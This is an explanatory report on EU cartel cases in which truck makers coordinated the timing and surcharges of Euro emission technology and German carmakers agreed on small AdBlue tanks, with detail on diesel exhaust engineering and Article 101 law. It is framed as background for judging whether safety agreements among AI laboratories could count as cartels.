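# Collusion among European truck and car makers over emissions technology, and what it implies for agreements among AI laboratories

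## Diesel exhaust limits, how the cleaning technology works, and EU cartel law

The European Commission, which enforces competition law for the European Union, has punished two cartels in which vehicle makers coordinated on cleaning diesel exhaust. In 2016 it found that truck makers had colluded on prices, on when to introduce new emissions technology and on passing its cost on to buyers. In 2021 it found that three German car groups, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen, had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Most cartels fix prices or divide up customers, but the car case involved no price-fixing.

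Some people in artificial intelligence have proposed that the leading laboratories agree to slow or stop specified work for the sake of safety. Like the truck and car makers' agreements, this would be an agreement among competitors about how they develop a technology, and competition law might or might not treat it as a cartel. The answer depends on what the vehicle makers did in both cases, and understanding that requires some knowledge of engineering and of one article of an EU treaty.

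### Nitrogen oxides and the Euro standards

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel. At that heat and pressure, some of the nitrogen in the air combines with oxygen to form harmful gases called nitrogen oxides, or NOx. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, an English High Court judgment on diesel cars, describes a trade-off. A hot burn with plenty of oxygen uses the fuel more completely and leaves less soot and carbon monoxide, but it makes more NOx. Engineers can cool the burn by feeding some exhaust back into the engine, but this generally worsens fuel economy and produces more soot.

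NOx does the most harm to people in towns, where most driving takes place. It damages health directly, helps form fine particles and ground-level ozone, and acidifies ecosystems. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an economic study of the car cartel, cites European Environment Agency figures that road transport produced about 40% of the EU's NOx, and that diesel vehicles produced 80% of that share. The EU sets legal limits because most of the harm falls on people other than the driver, which leaves buyers little reason to pay for a cleaner engine.

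These limits come in numbered stages called the Euro standards, usually written with Roman numerals for trucks and Arabic numerals for cars. NOx limits are set in grams per kilowatt-hour of engine work for trucks and in grams per kilometre for cars. The truck limits below come from DieselNet's *EU* guide to heavy-duty engines and apply to the transient test, in which the load on the engine varies as it does in driving.

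| Standard | NOx limit for diesels | New types from | All new vehicles from | Year of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro III (trucks) | 5.0 g/kWh | October 2000 | October 2001 | 1999 |
| Euro IV (trucks) | 3.5 g/kWh | October 2005 | October 2006 | 1999 |
| Euro V (trucks) | 2.0 g/kWh | October 2008 | October 2009 | 1999 |
| Euro VI (trucks) | 0.46 g/kWh | 31 December 2012 | 31 December 2013 | 2009 |
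| Euro 5 (cars) | 0.18 g/km | September 2009 | January 2011 | 2007 |
| Euro 6 (cars) | 0.08 g/km | September 2014 | September 2015 | 2007 |

Each standard has two dates because models already on sale get at least a year longer to comply than newly designed ones. Euro VI also changed the test cycle, so the 2.0 and 0.46 limits are not strictly comparable. The 0.08 limit for cars is still current, and DieselNet's *EU* guide to cars and light trucks shows the same figure under Euro 7, which applies to new types from 29 November 2026.

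The last column matters most for the cartels. Legislators set the limits years before they take effect. A single directive of December 1999 set the truck limits for 2000, 2005 and 2008, according to the European Parliament's summary of it, *Air pollution* (1999). The European Commission's *COM(2003)522* (2003), a later proposal, shows that the 2008 limit still needed confirmation. Carmakers learned of Euro 6 more than seven years ahead, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007). Its preamble explains that the early announcement was meant to provide "long-term, Europe-wide planning security for vehicle manufacturers".

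A maker with that much notice can meet the deadline or launch a compliant engine early. For trucks, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 595/2009* (2009) required national authorities to approve Euro VI vehicles early if a maker asked, once the technical rules were in force. It also let governments subsidise early buyers up to the extra cost of the equipment. Rewards for early adoption can work; DieselNet credits the road-toll discounts Germany introduced in 2005 with stimulating the early launch of Euro V trucks.

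A maker can also go below the limit. A diesel car that emits 0.05 g/km is as lawful as one that emits 0.08. The Commission calls this "over-fulfilment", which its press release on the car case, reprinted by EUbusiness, explains as cleaning "beyond and above the legal requirements". Early launch and over-fulfilment both cost money, and both let one maker outdo another. The truck makers coordinated on the timing of new technology, and the carmakers coordinated on over-fulfilment.

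### From the AdBlue tank to the catalyst

Truck makers met the first three standards by improving the engine itself. Catalytic cleaning of the exhaust became effectively necessary only with Euro IV and V, according to AECC's *Heavy-duty Vehicles*, a page by the trade association of catalyst makers. The car case centres on selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which was used in trucks first and which carmakers then adopted for their larger diesels to meet Euro 6. Small diesels could use a lean NOx trap instead, which is easier to fit and needs no extra fluid but increases fuel consumption.

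SCR treats exhaust after it leaves the engine. The vehicle carries a separate tank of urea solution, best known by the trade name AdBlue. An injector sprays the solution into the exhaust pipe, where the heat turns the urea into ammonia. The mixture then passes over a catalyst, where the ammonia reacts with the NOx to form harmless nitrogen and water. Portolano's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, a law firm's note on the case, says SCR can cut NOx by 90%.

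The reaction uses up the ammonia, so the amount of AdBlue injected limits how much NOx the catalyst can remove. Software in the vehicle continually sets the dose. The right dose depends on how much NOx the engine is producing and how hot the catalyst is, which both change with load, speed and altitude. The catalyst stops removing NOx when the AdBlue runs out, so the truck regulation forbids operators to drive without it and calls for technical rules that prevent a truck from operating with an empty AdBlue tank.

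Truck drivers refill AdBlue often, but carmakers wanted a tank that would last a year, so that a garage could fill it at the annual service and owners would never have to think about it. According to Alé-Chilet and colleagues, they wanted this because they feared that an extra chore would push buyers towards petrol cars, and because refilling was awkward for private owners at the time, since the AdBlue pumps at filling stations were built for trucks and many cars needed a mechanic to reset the system afterwards.

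The annual refill ties the size of the tank to the cleaning of the exhaust. Engineers express AdBlue use as a dosage, the litres of AdBlue used per litre of diesel burned, given as a percentage. The tank must then hold:

AdBlue needed = dosage × diesel burned between refills

A car that covers 20,000 km a year and uses 5 litres of diesel per 100 km burns 1,000 litres between annual services. At a dosage of 3%, it needs 30 litres of AdBlue over that period. With a 16-litre tank, the average size that Alé-Chilet and colleagues found in their European data, it can dose at only 1.6%, a little over half that rate. The 3% is an illustration, since the dosage a car needs varies with its engine, but the same calculation works for any dosage.

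A maker can compensate for a 16-litre tank by having owners refill it more often. Refilling every 10,000 km supports AdBlue use equal to 3.2% of diesel use. The maker can also tune the engine to produce less NOx, though this uses more fuel. A small tank is therefore neither illegal nor proof that a car is dirty. But the tank size and refill interval together limit how much AdBlue the car can use per litre of diesel, on average. Rivals who agree on both numbers have largely agreed on how well their cars will clean their exhaust, even if they never discuss NOx.

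### Laboratory tests, national authorities and defeat devices

Before a maker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority must approve it. For cars in the cartel years, approval required a laboratory test in which a testing company ran a sample car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, the New European Driving Cycle, and measured its exhaust emissions. A more realistic laboratory cycle replaced it from September 2017, and the EU began to phase in road tests that year. Truck makers had engines tested on a bench, and Euro VI added measurements on trucks in use.

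Regulators could learn little from the laboratory test about how an SCR system worked in ordinary driving. They could not observe how much NOx left the engine before treatment, and, as Alé-Chilet and colleagues point out, they could hardly know what dosage a given car needed, because that depended on how the maker had tuned the engine. On the road, diesel cars turned out to emit three times the NOx limit on average.

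The EU writes the limits, but member states enforce them. They supervise the approvals and set the penalties, which under both regulations must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A country with a large car industry therefore polices its own manufacturers. According to Alé-Chilet and colleagues, a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed in their legal duty to monitor the ban on defeat devices.

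A defeat device is software or hardware that makes a vehicle clean its exhaust better in the official test than on the road. EU law prohibits such devices, with narrow exceptions, such as to prevent engine damage. The best-known example was in a Volkswagen engine. It detected when a test was under way and switched the engine to a dirtier mode afterwards, which led the US Environmental Protection Agency to issue a notice of violation in September 2015.

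Installing a defeat device is a different offence from collusion. One company can do it alone and in secret, and it breaks vehicle approval law. Collusion takes at least two companies, breaks competition law, and can involve cars that pass every test without a defeat device. The two offences can be connected, because a maker whose AdBlue tank is too small has a motive to save AdBlue outside the laboratory. But Alé-Chilet and colleagues, who think the German carmakers implicitly coordinated on breaking the emissions limit, found no evidence of an explicit agreement on defeat devices.

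### Article 101 of the EU Treaty

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's rule against cartels, prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. A shared understanding counts as an agreement even if nothing is signed. A concerted practice is a looser arrangement in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing uncertainty about what their rivals will do, for example by telling each other their plans and then acting on what they hear.

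The words "object or effect" refer to two kinds of restriction. Some coordination is by its nature so likely to harm competition that EU law prohibits it without proof of its actual effects. This is a restriction by object, and price-fixing is the standard example. In any other case, the Commission must prove a restriction by effect by comparing the market as it was with the market as it would have been without the agreement.

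A company accused of a restriction by object cannot defend itself by showing that the plan was never carried out. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, a legal commentary on the car case, notes that such an infringement "does not need any implementation". The European Commission put the carmakers' conduct in this category, and its competition department's letter to the companies, *Case AT.40178* (2021), called the conduct "by its very nature capable of restricting competition". The finding is serious, but it does not establish that any car was dirtier as a result, or by how much. Economists estimate any such effect, and national courts decide what buyers lost.

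Article 101(1) also gives examples of what it forbids. Point (a) covers price-fixing. Point (b) covers agreements that limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment, so the Treaty expressly covers an agreement to hold back a technology, even if the parties never discuss prices. The Commission had rarely relied on that wording. According to *The car emission cleaning cartel*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, the 2021 decision was the Commission's first against a cartel to rest on technical development alone.

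Engineers from rival firms may still work together. For example, the Commission said in its letter that it saw no reason to investigate the carmakers' standard filler neck for AdBlue, because a common neck lets drivers use any bottle or pump and does not appear to make exhaust cleaning less effective.

Companies that have restricted competition can also invoke Article 101(3), which exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must be indispensable to achieving these gains, and the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The companies must prove all four. In principle, even a restriction by object can qualify, although few do. Whether an agreement among AI laboratories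 could qualify is harder to determine, and depends largely on what counts as a benefit to consumers.

Cartels are secret, so the Commission reduces or waives fines for members that provide information. Under its leniency policy, the first member to report a cartel can receive full immunity from fines, and later applicants can receive a reduction if they supply useful evidence. Daimler avoided a fine in the car case by reporting the cartel first. The policy gives each cartel member reason to worry that another will report before it does.

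Settlement is a separate procedure, and a company can benefit from both. In a settlement, the companies admit that they took part in the cartel and accept liability, and the Commission takes 10% off their fines. The process can be quick. In the car case, the carmakers had filed their formal submissions by 28 April 2021, according to the European Commission's (2021) summary in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission sent its written objections on 21 May, the companies confirmed that these matched their submissions, and the decision followed on 8 July. Settlement saves the Commission work because it need not prove contested facts at length, but the decision is much shorter than an ordinary one and discloses less of the evidence to outsiders.

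## How truck makers coordinated the timing and price of cleaner engines, 1997 to 2011

Five of the six truck makers settled, so the Commission's decision against them, dated 19 July 2016, is short. The public version is just over thirty pages, where 100 to 200 would be normal, according to The Mover's *Summary Of European Commission Settlement Decision In Truck Cartel Case* (2017), a law firm's digest. Scania did not settle, so the Commission had to prove its case against the company through the ordinary procedure. It issued a second decision on 27 September 2017, which Scania challenged in court. Most of the public detail about the emissions side of the cartel comes from the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2022), in which the judges reviewed the documents. The court blanked out the name of every company except Scania, so readers often can't tell which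 maker wrote what.

Both times, the Commission defined the infringement as collusion on prices, on launch dates for Euro III to VI technology, and on passing on the cost of that technology. It lasted from 17 January 1997 to 18 January 2011 and covered the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

### Six makers and their list prices

The members were MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco, DAF and Scania. Margrethe Vestager (2017), then the EU's competition commissioner, said in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on fining Scania for participating in trucks cartel* that together they made more than nine in ten of the medium (6 to 16 tonnes) and heavy (over 16 tonnes) trucks sold in Europe. Scania specialised in heavy trucks.

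Only businesses buy trucks, and they order them to specification from hundreds of options. The University of Wrocław's *Cases Article 101 TFEU* (2022), a teaching text that closely follows the 2016 decision, describes how trucks are priced. Headquarters sets a gross list price. The maker's national distributor pays headquarters a price based on that list, the dealer pays the distributor, and the buyer negotiates a final net price, usually far below the gross list price.

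The makers colluded on list prices, which nobody pays, but the Commission held that every later price in the chain derives from the list, directly or indirectly. Between 2000 and 2006, all but one of the makers adopted lists with harmonised prices for the whole European Economic Area, so a single decision at headquarters affected prices in every country. The Commission accepted, however, that a higher list price might raise the buyer's final price by a smaller proportion, or not at all.

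The makers already knew a good deal about one another from public registers of truck registrations and from figures on orders, stocks and delivery times that some industry associations circulated. They also used mystery shoppers, and customers showed them rivals' offers in the hope of a better price. But they could not learn from these sources what their rivals planned to do next. In its 2016 decision, the Commission named rivals' intentions on list prices as one of the uncertainties that remained in this market, and the cartel members shared those intentions with each other.

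### From headquarters to the German subsidiaries

Senior managers from all six makers first met in Brussels in January 1997. Until 2004, managers at this level met several times a year at association venues, trade fairs and product demonstrations, and sometimes on occasions arranged only for the cartel. They phoned and emailed each other between meetings. Scania organised some of the meetings, and Vestager quoted one of its invitations: "I expect from every member of our group a proper preparation."

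At these meetings the managers told each other their planned list-price increases, and in some cases agreed on them. They occasionally discussed net prices in particular countries. In 1997 and 1998, members also met in pairs to exchange information so they could harmonise their price lists, and when the euro arrived they discussed cutting their rebates.

The Commission identified two further levels of contact. Between 2000 and 2008, less senior headquarters employees met to exchange technical information, and also discussed prices. In July 2001, according to the General Court, these employees discussed what their German colleagues were telling each other, which they thought went "too far" and was "potentially dangerous". They agreed to limit their own exchanges to products and technology. But in Lyon in February 2005, one maker told the others that it would raise the price of one of its models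 by 5%.

Those German colleagues worked for the makers' German subsidiaries and formed the third level. Sources differ on when it began. The Commission's Scania decision dates the German meetings from 2004, the law firm's digest of the 2016 decision dates discussions through the German subsidiaries from at least August 2002, and the July 2001 conversation implies some exchange before that. In 2004 the senior managers stopped meeting, and the German subsidiaries became the main channel. They were well placed for this because, once a maker had one price list for Europe, anyone who knew about its next increase in Germany knew something about its prices in every European market.

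EUbusiness reported that the later exchanges were mostly electronic. Participants usually entered their planned price increases, not yet public, in a spreadsheet split by maker and standard model. Late in 2004, for example, a DAF employee emailed the other makers' German subsidiaries to ask what increases they planned for 2005, and a few days later everyone had the compiled answers. Most members also exchanged their truck configurators, the software that lists every model and option. Some configurators gave only technical information, but many contained detailed gross prices, so a rival could work out the list price of any possible truck and compare it with its own.

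The exchanges continued until shortly before the Commission's inspectors arrived on 18 January 2011. Members had collected figures on price increases for November 2010 and January 2011. The inspectors came after MAN had reported the cartel in return for immunity.

### Launch dates and surcharges, from Euro III to Euro VI

The firmest finding on emissions is that truck makers agreed in Brussels on 6 April 1998 not to offer Euro III trucks before the law made them compulsory, and agreed on a range for the extra charge. They met alongside an industry association's meeting, and headquarters representatives of all five makers that later settled were there. The Commission described the agreement in recital 52 of its 2016 decision, one of the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that come before the formal ruling. The passage appears in the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Royal Mail Group Limited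 v DAF Trucks Limited & Others* (2020), a judgment in truck buyers' claims for damages.

The makers were tying their launches to a deadline that the EU had not yet adopted. The meeting took place two and a half years before the first Euro III deadline, in October 2000, and twenty months before the directive that fixed the limits.

The General Court worked from minutes of the same meeting and also found an agreement not to introduce the technology before it became mandatory. But it described only an exchange of information about passing on the cost, whereas the Commission's 2016 decision recorded an agreed range for the surcharge. Neither gives figures for that range. The evidence that Scania took part is also indirect, since the court inferred its participation from a reference in the minutes to "all members" of a body whose name the court removed. The five settling makers, by contrast, accepted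 the facts in the 2016 decision, including the range.

For Euro IV, the makers chose their own introduction date. Senior managers met in Gothenburg on 10 and 11 April 2003, and one participant's handwritten notes record a discussion of sales from October 2004. According to the notes, Scania and another maker "can introduce earlier, but don't want to". On 8 May, one of the makers sent the others a fax confirming the agreement. The sender reported that one company doubted everybody would keep their promises but accepted a market introduction in September 2004. "Very clearly, we should not offer it before this date in sales", the sender wrote, and asked anyone who could not commit to reply.

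The Euro IV agreement stopped any one maker from introducing the technology before the others. Unlike the Euro III agreement, it did not hold the technology back until the legal deadline, because September 2004 was thirteen months before Euro IV became compulsory for new types of truck.

One cartel member told the Commission that it had introduced Euro IV technology before the agreed date, and that this had prompted a complaint from one of the senior managers in the group. On 16 September 2004, that manager had emailed the others to say that he would not attend their next meeting, in Hanover, and that he was disappointed with some colleagues, one in particular, over their "communication around Euro 4 and 5". The senior managers' exchanges stopped after the incident.

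The makers' German subsidiaries also discussed the surcharges that December. One maker said it would charge €5,410 for the step from Euro III to Euro IV. On 2 December an employee of Scania's German subsidiary asked the others when they would deliver Euro IV and V engines and at what gross price. One replied with surcharges of €11,500 for Euro IV and €14,800 for Euro V, and on 17 December the Scania employee sent round the answers he had collected. The second Euro IV figure is more than twice the first. The two may refer to different trucks, but they do not look like a common surcharge. By this stage the makers were telling each other what they would charge, but the documents the court described contain no agreement on an amount.

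At a meeting in Munich on 4 and 5 July 2005, the makers exchanged information on the cost of meeting Euro IV. (The UK tribunal gives the year as 2004, but the General Court and the law firm's digest give 2005.) One participant reported back to his company that Scania already had 2,000 orders for Euro IV engines. He also reported that 6,000 Euro V trucks had already been sold and that customers were not disputing the Euro V price increase, which would help a rival decide whether to insist on its own surcharge. The reported sales also show that Euro V trucks were on the market more than three years before the October 2008 deadline, in the year Germany introduced toll discounts for cleaner trucks.

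In September 2005 the makers compared launch dates and prices for Euro IV and V models. Their German subsidiaries discussed price increases for the two standards again in April 2006 and March 2008.

Truck makers discussed Euro VI in 2009, the year of the regulation that introduced it. On 21 July, an employee of one maker proposed it for the agenda of a meeting that Scania's German subsidiary was organising, and asked, "are we allowed and do we want to talk about this?" At the meeting, on 17 and 18 September, the competitors exchanged information on when they would introduce Euro VI technology and on their price increases for 2010. Scania did not dispute this evidence.

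| Standard | First compulsory date | Launch date | Extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro III | October 2000 | Agreed in April 1998: not before compulsory | Range agreed in April 1998, according to the 2016 decision |
| Euro IV | October 2005 | Agreed in April and May 2003: September 2004 | Planned charges exchanged from December 2004 |
| Euro V | October 2008 | Plans exchanged in 2004 and 2005 | Planned charges exchanged from December 2004 |
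| Euro VI | 31 December 2012 | Plans exchanged in September 2009 | No specific charge in the published evidence; general increases for 2010 exchanged |

The Commission also found in the Scania decision, in general terms, that the senior managers had agreed on timing and costs for Euro V. The General Court's account of the evidence gives no agreed date for Euro V.

### Why a common date and a common surcharge support each other

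A maker can undo an arrangement like the one for Euro III by selling the cleaner truck early, or by selling it on the common date and absorbing some of the extra cost. Either move undermines the arrangement on both timing and price. In an invented example, the new exhaust equipment adds €8,000 to the cost of building a truck, and the makers want buyers to pay all of it.

An early launch can undermine the agreed surcharge as well as the agreed date. Before the deadline, a haulier can still buy the older model, which does the same work for €8,000 less. Cleaner exhaust earns most hauliers nothing, so a maker that launches early will probably have to discount the new truck to sell many. If it adds only €3,000 to the price, buyers start to take that offer to the other makers, as they commonly did with competing offers. The others then struggle to charge €8,000 extra for their own cleaner trucks.

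After the deadline, makers can no longer sell the older model new. A haulier who needs a new truck must buy the cleaner version, so the makers can recover the full €8,000 as long as none of them charges less. Waiting for the deadline therefore protects the surcharge.

The surcharge, in turn, helps keep the makers to the agreed launch date. If they agree only on a date, each has reason to expect a rival to launch at a low price. A maker that expects a price war has more to gain by selling earlier, while no rival is selling a cleaner truck and it can win the buyers who want one for their image or for a lower road toll. An agreed surcharge makes the common launch more profitable, so a maker that sells early has more to lose.

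The quarrel of September 2004 fits this reasoning, at least as it applies to the launch date. One early launch ended seven years of senior managers' meetings. But the companies continued to exchange prices through their German subsidiaries, so they evidently still found this useful without a fixed launch date.

The Commission reasoned that new technology raises the list price of the models that carry it. A maker that knows when a rival will launch its Euro IV trucks, and how much extra it will charge for them, therefore knows when and by how much that rival's list prices will rise. For this reason, the Commission described the talks on launch dates as related and complementary to the collusion on prices.

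### How much the Commission found about emissions

The settlement decision is mostly about prices, although two of the three topics that the European Commission (2016) named when announcing it concern emissions. Of the eighteen recitals that describe the conduct, the UK tribunal identified only five that bear on emissions. The Commission summed up the makers' economic aim as distorting independent price setting. When it assessed the gravity of Scania's infringement, it gave three reasons, none of which concerned launch dates: price coordination is among the most serious infringements, the cartel covered the whole European Economic Area, and its members held over 90% of the market.

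The Commission said in its press release, reprinted in trucksales' *Commission fines truck makers 2.93 billion*, that the collusion was "not aimed at avoiding or manipulating compliance with the new emission standards". A maker that waits until the deadline to sell a cleaner truck has fully complied with the law. The Commission did not accuse the truck makers of using defeat devices or of agreeing to miss a limit.

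In 2020 the Competition Appeal Tribunal had to decide which findings in the 2016 decision were binding, because a national court hearing a damages claim may not contradict a Commission decision. It treated a recital as binding if the formal ruling depended on it or could not be understood without it. The April 1998 agreement on Euro III met this test, and so did the more general finding in recital 51 that the makers agreed on the timing and the extra charge for emissions technology at some point between 1997 and 2004. The tribunal could not tell whether this general finding went beyond Euro III. It regarded the rest as examples, so in its view a national court could find, without contradicting the decision, that the makers otherwise only exchanged information about emissions technology. The tribunal also noted that the 2016 decision gives no example of collusion on Euro VI.

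That judgment dealt only with the settlement decision. The Gothenburg notes, the fax and the 2009 email come from the Scania case and fill some of the gaps. With them, there is a strong case that the truck makers had an agreement on Euro IV. They also provide the missing example for Euro VI, although it shows only an exchange of plans.

Truck makers could break competition law by telling rivals their plans, even without agreeing on a date, because a concerted practice is enough for an infringement. Under earlier case law that the General Court relied on, an exchange of information has an anticompetitive object if it can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of the changes each competitor will make, even if the exchange has no direct connection with the prices consumers pay. Courts also presume that companies that stay in the market take account of what they have heard, unless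 the companies prove otherwise.

### Scania's defence and the replies of the two courts

In one of its nine pleas before the General Court, Scania argued that there had been no agreement on launch dates. It said the Euro standards came from legislation that every maker knew about, not from competition on innovation. It also said that it had always met each standard ahead of the deadline and had planned production six or seven years in advance, and that the makers' actual launch dates varied widely. The court rejected these arguments. The legislation set deadlines but did not require makers to tell each other when they would launch. A company can plan years ahead and still collude, and launch dates can vary among companies that know each other's plans.

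Another maker had told the Commission that the Gothenburg notes on Euro IV recorded no agreement, only a shared expectation that engines would probably not be ready before September 2004. The judges were not convinced, because this contradicted the plain wording of the notes and the fax. The sender of the angry email of September 2004 swore in an affidavit that the email arose from tension between two companies and that no agreement on a launch date existed. The court gave more weight to documents from the time than to a statement written years later for the Commission's investigation.

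Scania also pointed out that the sender of that email had not protested when Scania announced its own first Euro IV engine at a press conference on 31 March 2004. Scania argued that he surely would have if there had been an agreement. But Scania's press release gave September 2004 as the introduction date, which was the date the makers had agreed.

Scania argued that sharing launch dates could not count as a restriction by object, because it could not have delayed anything. It said that new emissions technology takes six or seven years to develop, that every maker launched before the deadlines, and that hardly anyone wanted the cleaner trucks until the law required them. The General Court did not decide whether these claims were true. It held that Scania had misunderstood the case against it. The Commission had classified the practices as a whole as a restriction by object. It had not treated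 the launch-date exchanges as a separate infringement, or as a restriction by object on their own, and its conclusion did not rest on any finding that the makers had obstructed the supply of new technology. The exchanges mattered because launch dates and surcharges revealed future prices.

The documents show truck makers agreeing to wait, but the legal finding that survived in court does not depend on their having sold any truck later than they would have on their own. Scania argued that they had not, and that argument remains unanswered. Other official statements obscure this important limit on the finding. In the Scania decision, the Commission wrote of a "coordinated delay" in introducing the technologies. Vestager, announcing that decision, said it was very important for truck makers to compete on environmentally friendly technology and to bring it to market as early as possible.

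More broadly, Scania disputed that 14 years of contacts made up a "single and continuous infringement". It argued that the Commission should have shown that each level of contact broke the law by itself before combining them. The court disagreed, holding that the Commission had to show that the contacts formed part of an overall plan with a single anticompetitive aim. The court found that they did, because the same companies discussed the same subjects at overlapping times and employees passed information between the levels. Scania also claimed that its German subsidiary had exchanged only list prices already in force, but the court pointed to exchanges in December 2004 about increases planned for 2005 and in September 2005 about increases planned for 2006.

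The Commission could fine the truck makers for the emissions agreements because it treated those agreements and the German price exchanges, which continued into 2011, as a single infringement. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and the UK tribunal noted that the Commission could not have fined the early years of the cartel if they had stood alone. The 1998 and 2003 agreements both came from the senior managers' meetings, which ended in September 2004, more than six years before the inspections.

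Scania also argued that the Commission could not rule on its conduct impartially after settling with the other five companies over the same facts. The General Court held that the Commission may settle with some companies and continue against another, provided it respects the presumption of innocence. The court dismissed Scania's entire action and upheld the fine of about €880 million (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Scania's action and maintains the fine*, 2022).

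Scania appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which dismissed the appeal on 1 February 2024. The court's official notice of the judgment, *Case C-251/22 P* (2024), lists the two-stage procedure, the single and continuous infringement and its geographic scope among the issues. The dismissal upheld the ruling that treats the launch-date agreements and the later price exchanges as a single and continuous infringement.

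## How three German carmakers agreed on AdBlue tanks, 2009 to 2014

On 8 July 2021, the European Commission ruled against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group for agreeing on how large an AdBlue tank to fit in a diesel car, how far the car should travel between refills, and how much AdBlue it should use over that distance. The truck makers' talks about cleaner engines had broken the law as part of a price cartel, but the carmakers' case involved no price-fixing.

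Less of the evidence is public than in the truck case. Only the German text of the decision is authentic, and all three companies settled instead of fighting on in court as Scania did. The Polish edition of the official summary, the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), covers the whole infringement in eight paragraphs. In July 2021 a member of the public asked for the minutes and correspondence of the carmakers' meetings. The Commission refused, arguing in its formal reply, *Beschluss der Europäischen Kommission nach Artikel 4 der Durchführungsbestimmungen* (2021), that companies would be less willing to report cartels if the papers they handed over became public. Such files can stay closed for 30 years or more.

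### The circles of five

Engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche held regular technical meetings called "circles of five". Audi and Porsche belong to the Volkswagen group, so the Commission counted three parties. Porsche was not developing its own SCR systems in these years, but the Commission held it liable for the whole period as a direct participant.

The German magazine *Der Spiegel* described a much larger network in July 2017. According to Fin24's *German carmakers colluded on diesel emissions* (2017), a news agency's account of the article, more than 200 employees had formed 60 working groups. These covered engines, brakes, gearboxes and other car parts, as well as the choice of suppliers and the prices of parts. The magazine wrote of "innumerable meetings" on diesel exhaust alone from 2006 onwards. The Commission formally investigated only a small part of this, SCR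 for diesel cars and particle filters for petrol cars, according to Wolters Kluwer.

The carmakers had good reasons to meet. They needed to make their larger diesels meet the Euro 6 limit by 2014, and SCR depends on things that no carmaker can arrange alone. Drivers need to find reliable AdBlue everywhere, the nozzle has to fit the car, and suppliers have to know what to build. The Commission accepted that the carmakers' legitimate cooperation had led to the development of SCR systems, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter* (2021).

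Alé-Chilet and colleagues found no evidence of collusion on prices, and they note that the engineers' working group operated separately from the companies' pricing departments. Margrethe Vestager, still in charge of competition at the Commission, said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", in a statement reprinted in IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers 875 million for restricting competition*.

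### The agreement of 25 June 2009

The Commission dated the start of the infringement to a meeting on 25 June 2009, where the carmakers agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe that would give a car an effective range of 10,000 km between refills. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km on average, so they thought most makers would need a tank of 8 to 10 litres.

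A car that uses 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km needs 8 to 10 litres to travel 10,000 km. If the car burns 5 litres of diesel per 100 km, the AdBlue dosage is 1.6% to 2% of its diesel consumption.

In 2011 the carmakers confirmed the small tank and its shorter refill interval as a medium-term aim for future models, and they continued to coordinate their planned tank sizes and ranges until the autumn of 2014. They also exchanged figures for the tank size, range and assumed average AdBlue consumption of individual models. They already knew a good deal about how their rivals might use SCR, and the Commission found that they learned more from these exchanges.

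Like the truck makers, the carmakers discussed whether to launch models that met a new emission limit before it took effect. The Commission recorded only the discussion, not an agreed date like those for Euro III and Euro IV trucks.

The infringement ended on 1 October 2014, when the carmakers, who had never introduced a uniform tank, confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on one. The Commission found that the tanks in their cars had remained much larger than the sizes they discussed, and that the distances the cars could drive between AdBlue refills had differed too. Press reports before the decision gave the impression that the small tanks were already in the cars. *Cartel scandals reveal auto industry its own worst enemy*, by the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment, repeats *Der Spiegel*'s claim that the companies had agreed on a limit of just 8 litres. That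 figure matches the lower end of the range of sizes agreed in 2009, but the carmakers only planned tanks that small.

### How a tank size revealed a rival's plans for clean exhaust

According to the Commission, the carmakers knew that various models could remove more NOx than the law required in some real driving conditions if the system injected more AdBlue. They also knew that this would empty the tank sooner or require a larger one. From the available data, they all expected AdBlue consumption to rise as the limits became stricter. They signalled to each other that they would not try to do better than the standards in force or, as Vestager put it in a statement quoted by Cleary Gottlieb, that "none of them would aim at cleaning above the minimum standard".

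Suppose one of the carmakers wants to sell the cleanest diesel on the market, and the car needs 1.5 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km. A 10-litre tank would run dry after about 6,700 km. To keep the range at 10,000 km, the car would need a 15-litre tank. Rivals would soon learn of either choice, because the tank size and refill interval appear in the car's published details. In this group they would probably find out well before the launch, since the makers were exchanging these figures for their models.

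If a carmaker keeps to the agreed tank size and range, its car can use no more than 1 litre of AdBlue per 1,000 km on average. The company then has little to advertise, whatever its engineers could have achieved. Each company could therefore infer from the agreed tank size and range roughly how much AdBlue its rivals' cars would use. It also knew from the shared estimate of consumption that the others had assumed the same need.

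That knowledge is valuable because a carmaker has to reserve space for the tank while it is still designing the car. A carmaker that doesn't know its competitors' plans might choose a bigger tank than it wants, in case one of them releases a cleaner diesel and makes its own look dirty. The carmakers could drop that precaution once they had heard from each other that nobody planned to go further than the law. According to the Commission's press release, quoted by DieselNet, they "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on cleaning emissions beyond the legal requirement and on how far a car could drive between AdBlue refills.

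Clean exhaust and infrequent AdBlue refills are separate selling points. With a tank of a given size, a carmaker has to trade one against the other, because cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue and shortens the range between refills. A bigger tank lets it improve both. By aiming for small tanks, the carmakers limited what any of them could offer on either count, which is why the Commission found that they had restricted competition on "product characteristics relevant for the customers", in the words of the press release carried by the news site EU Reporter.

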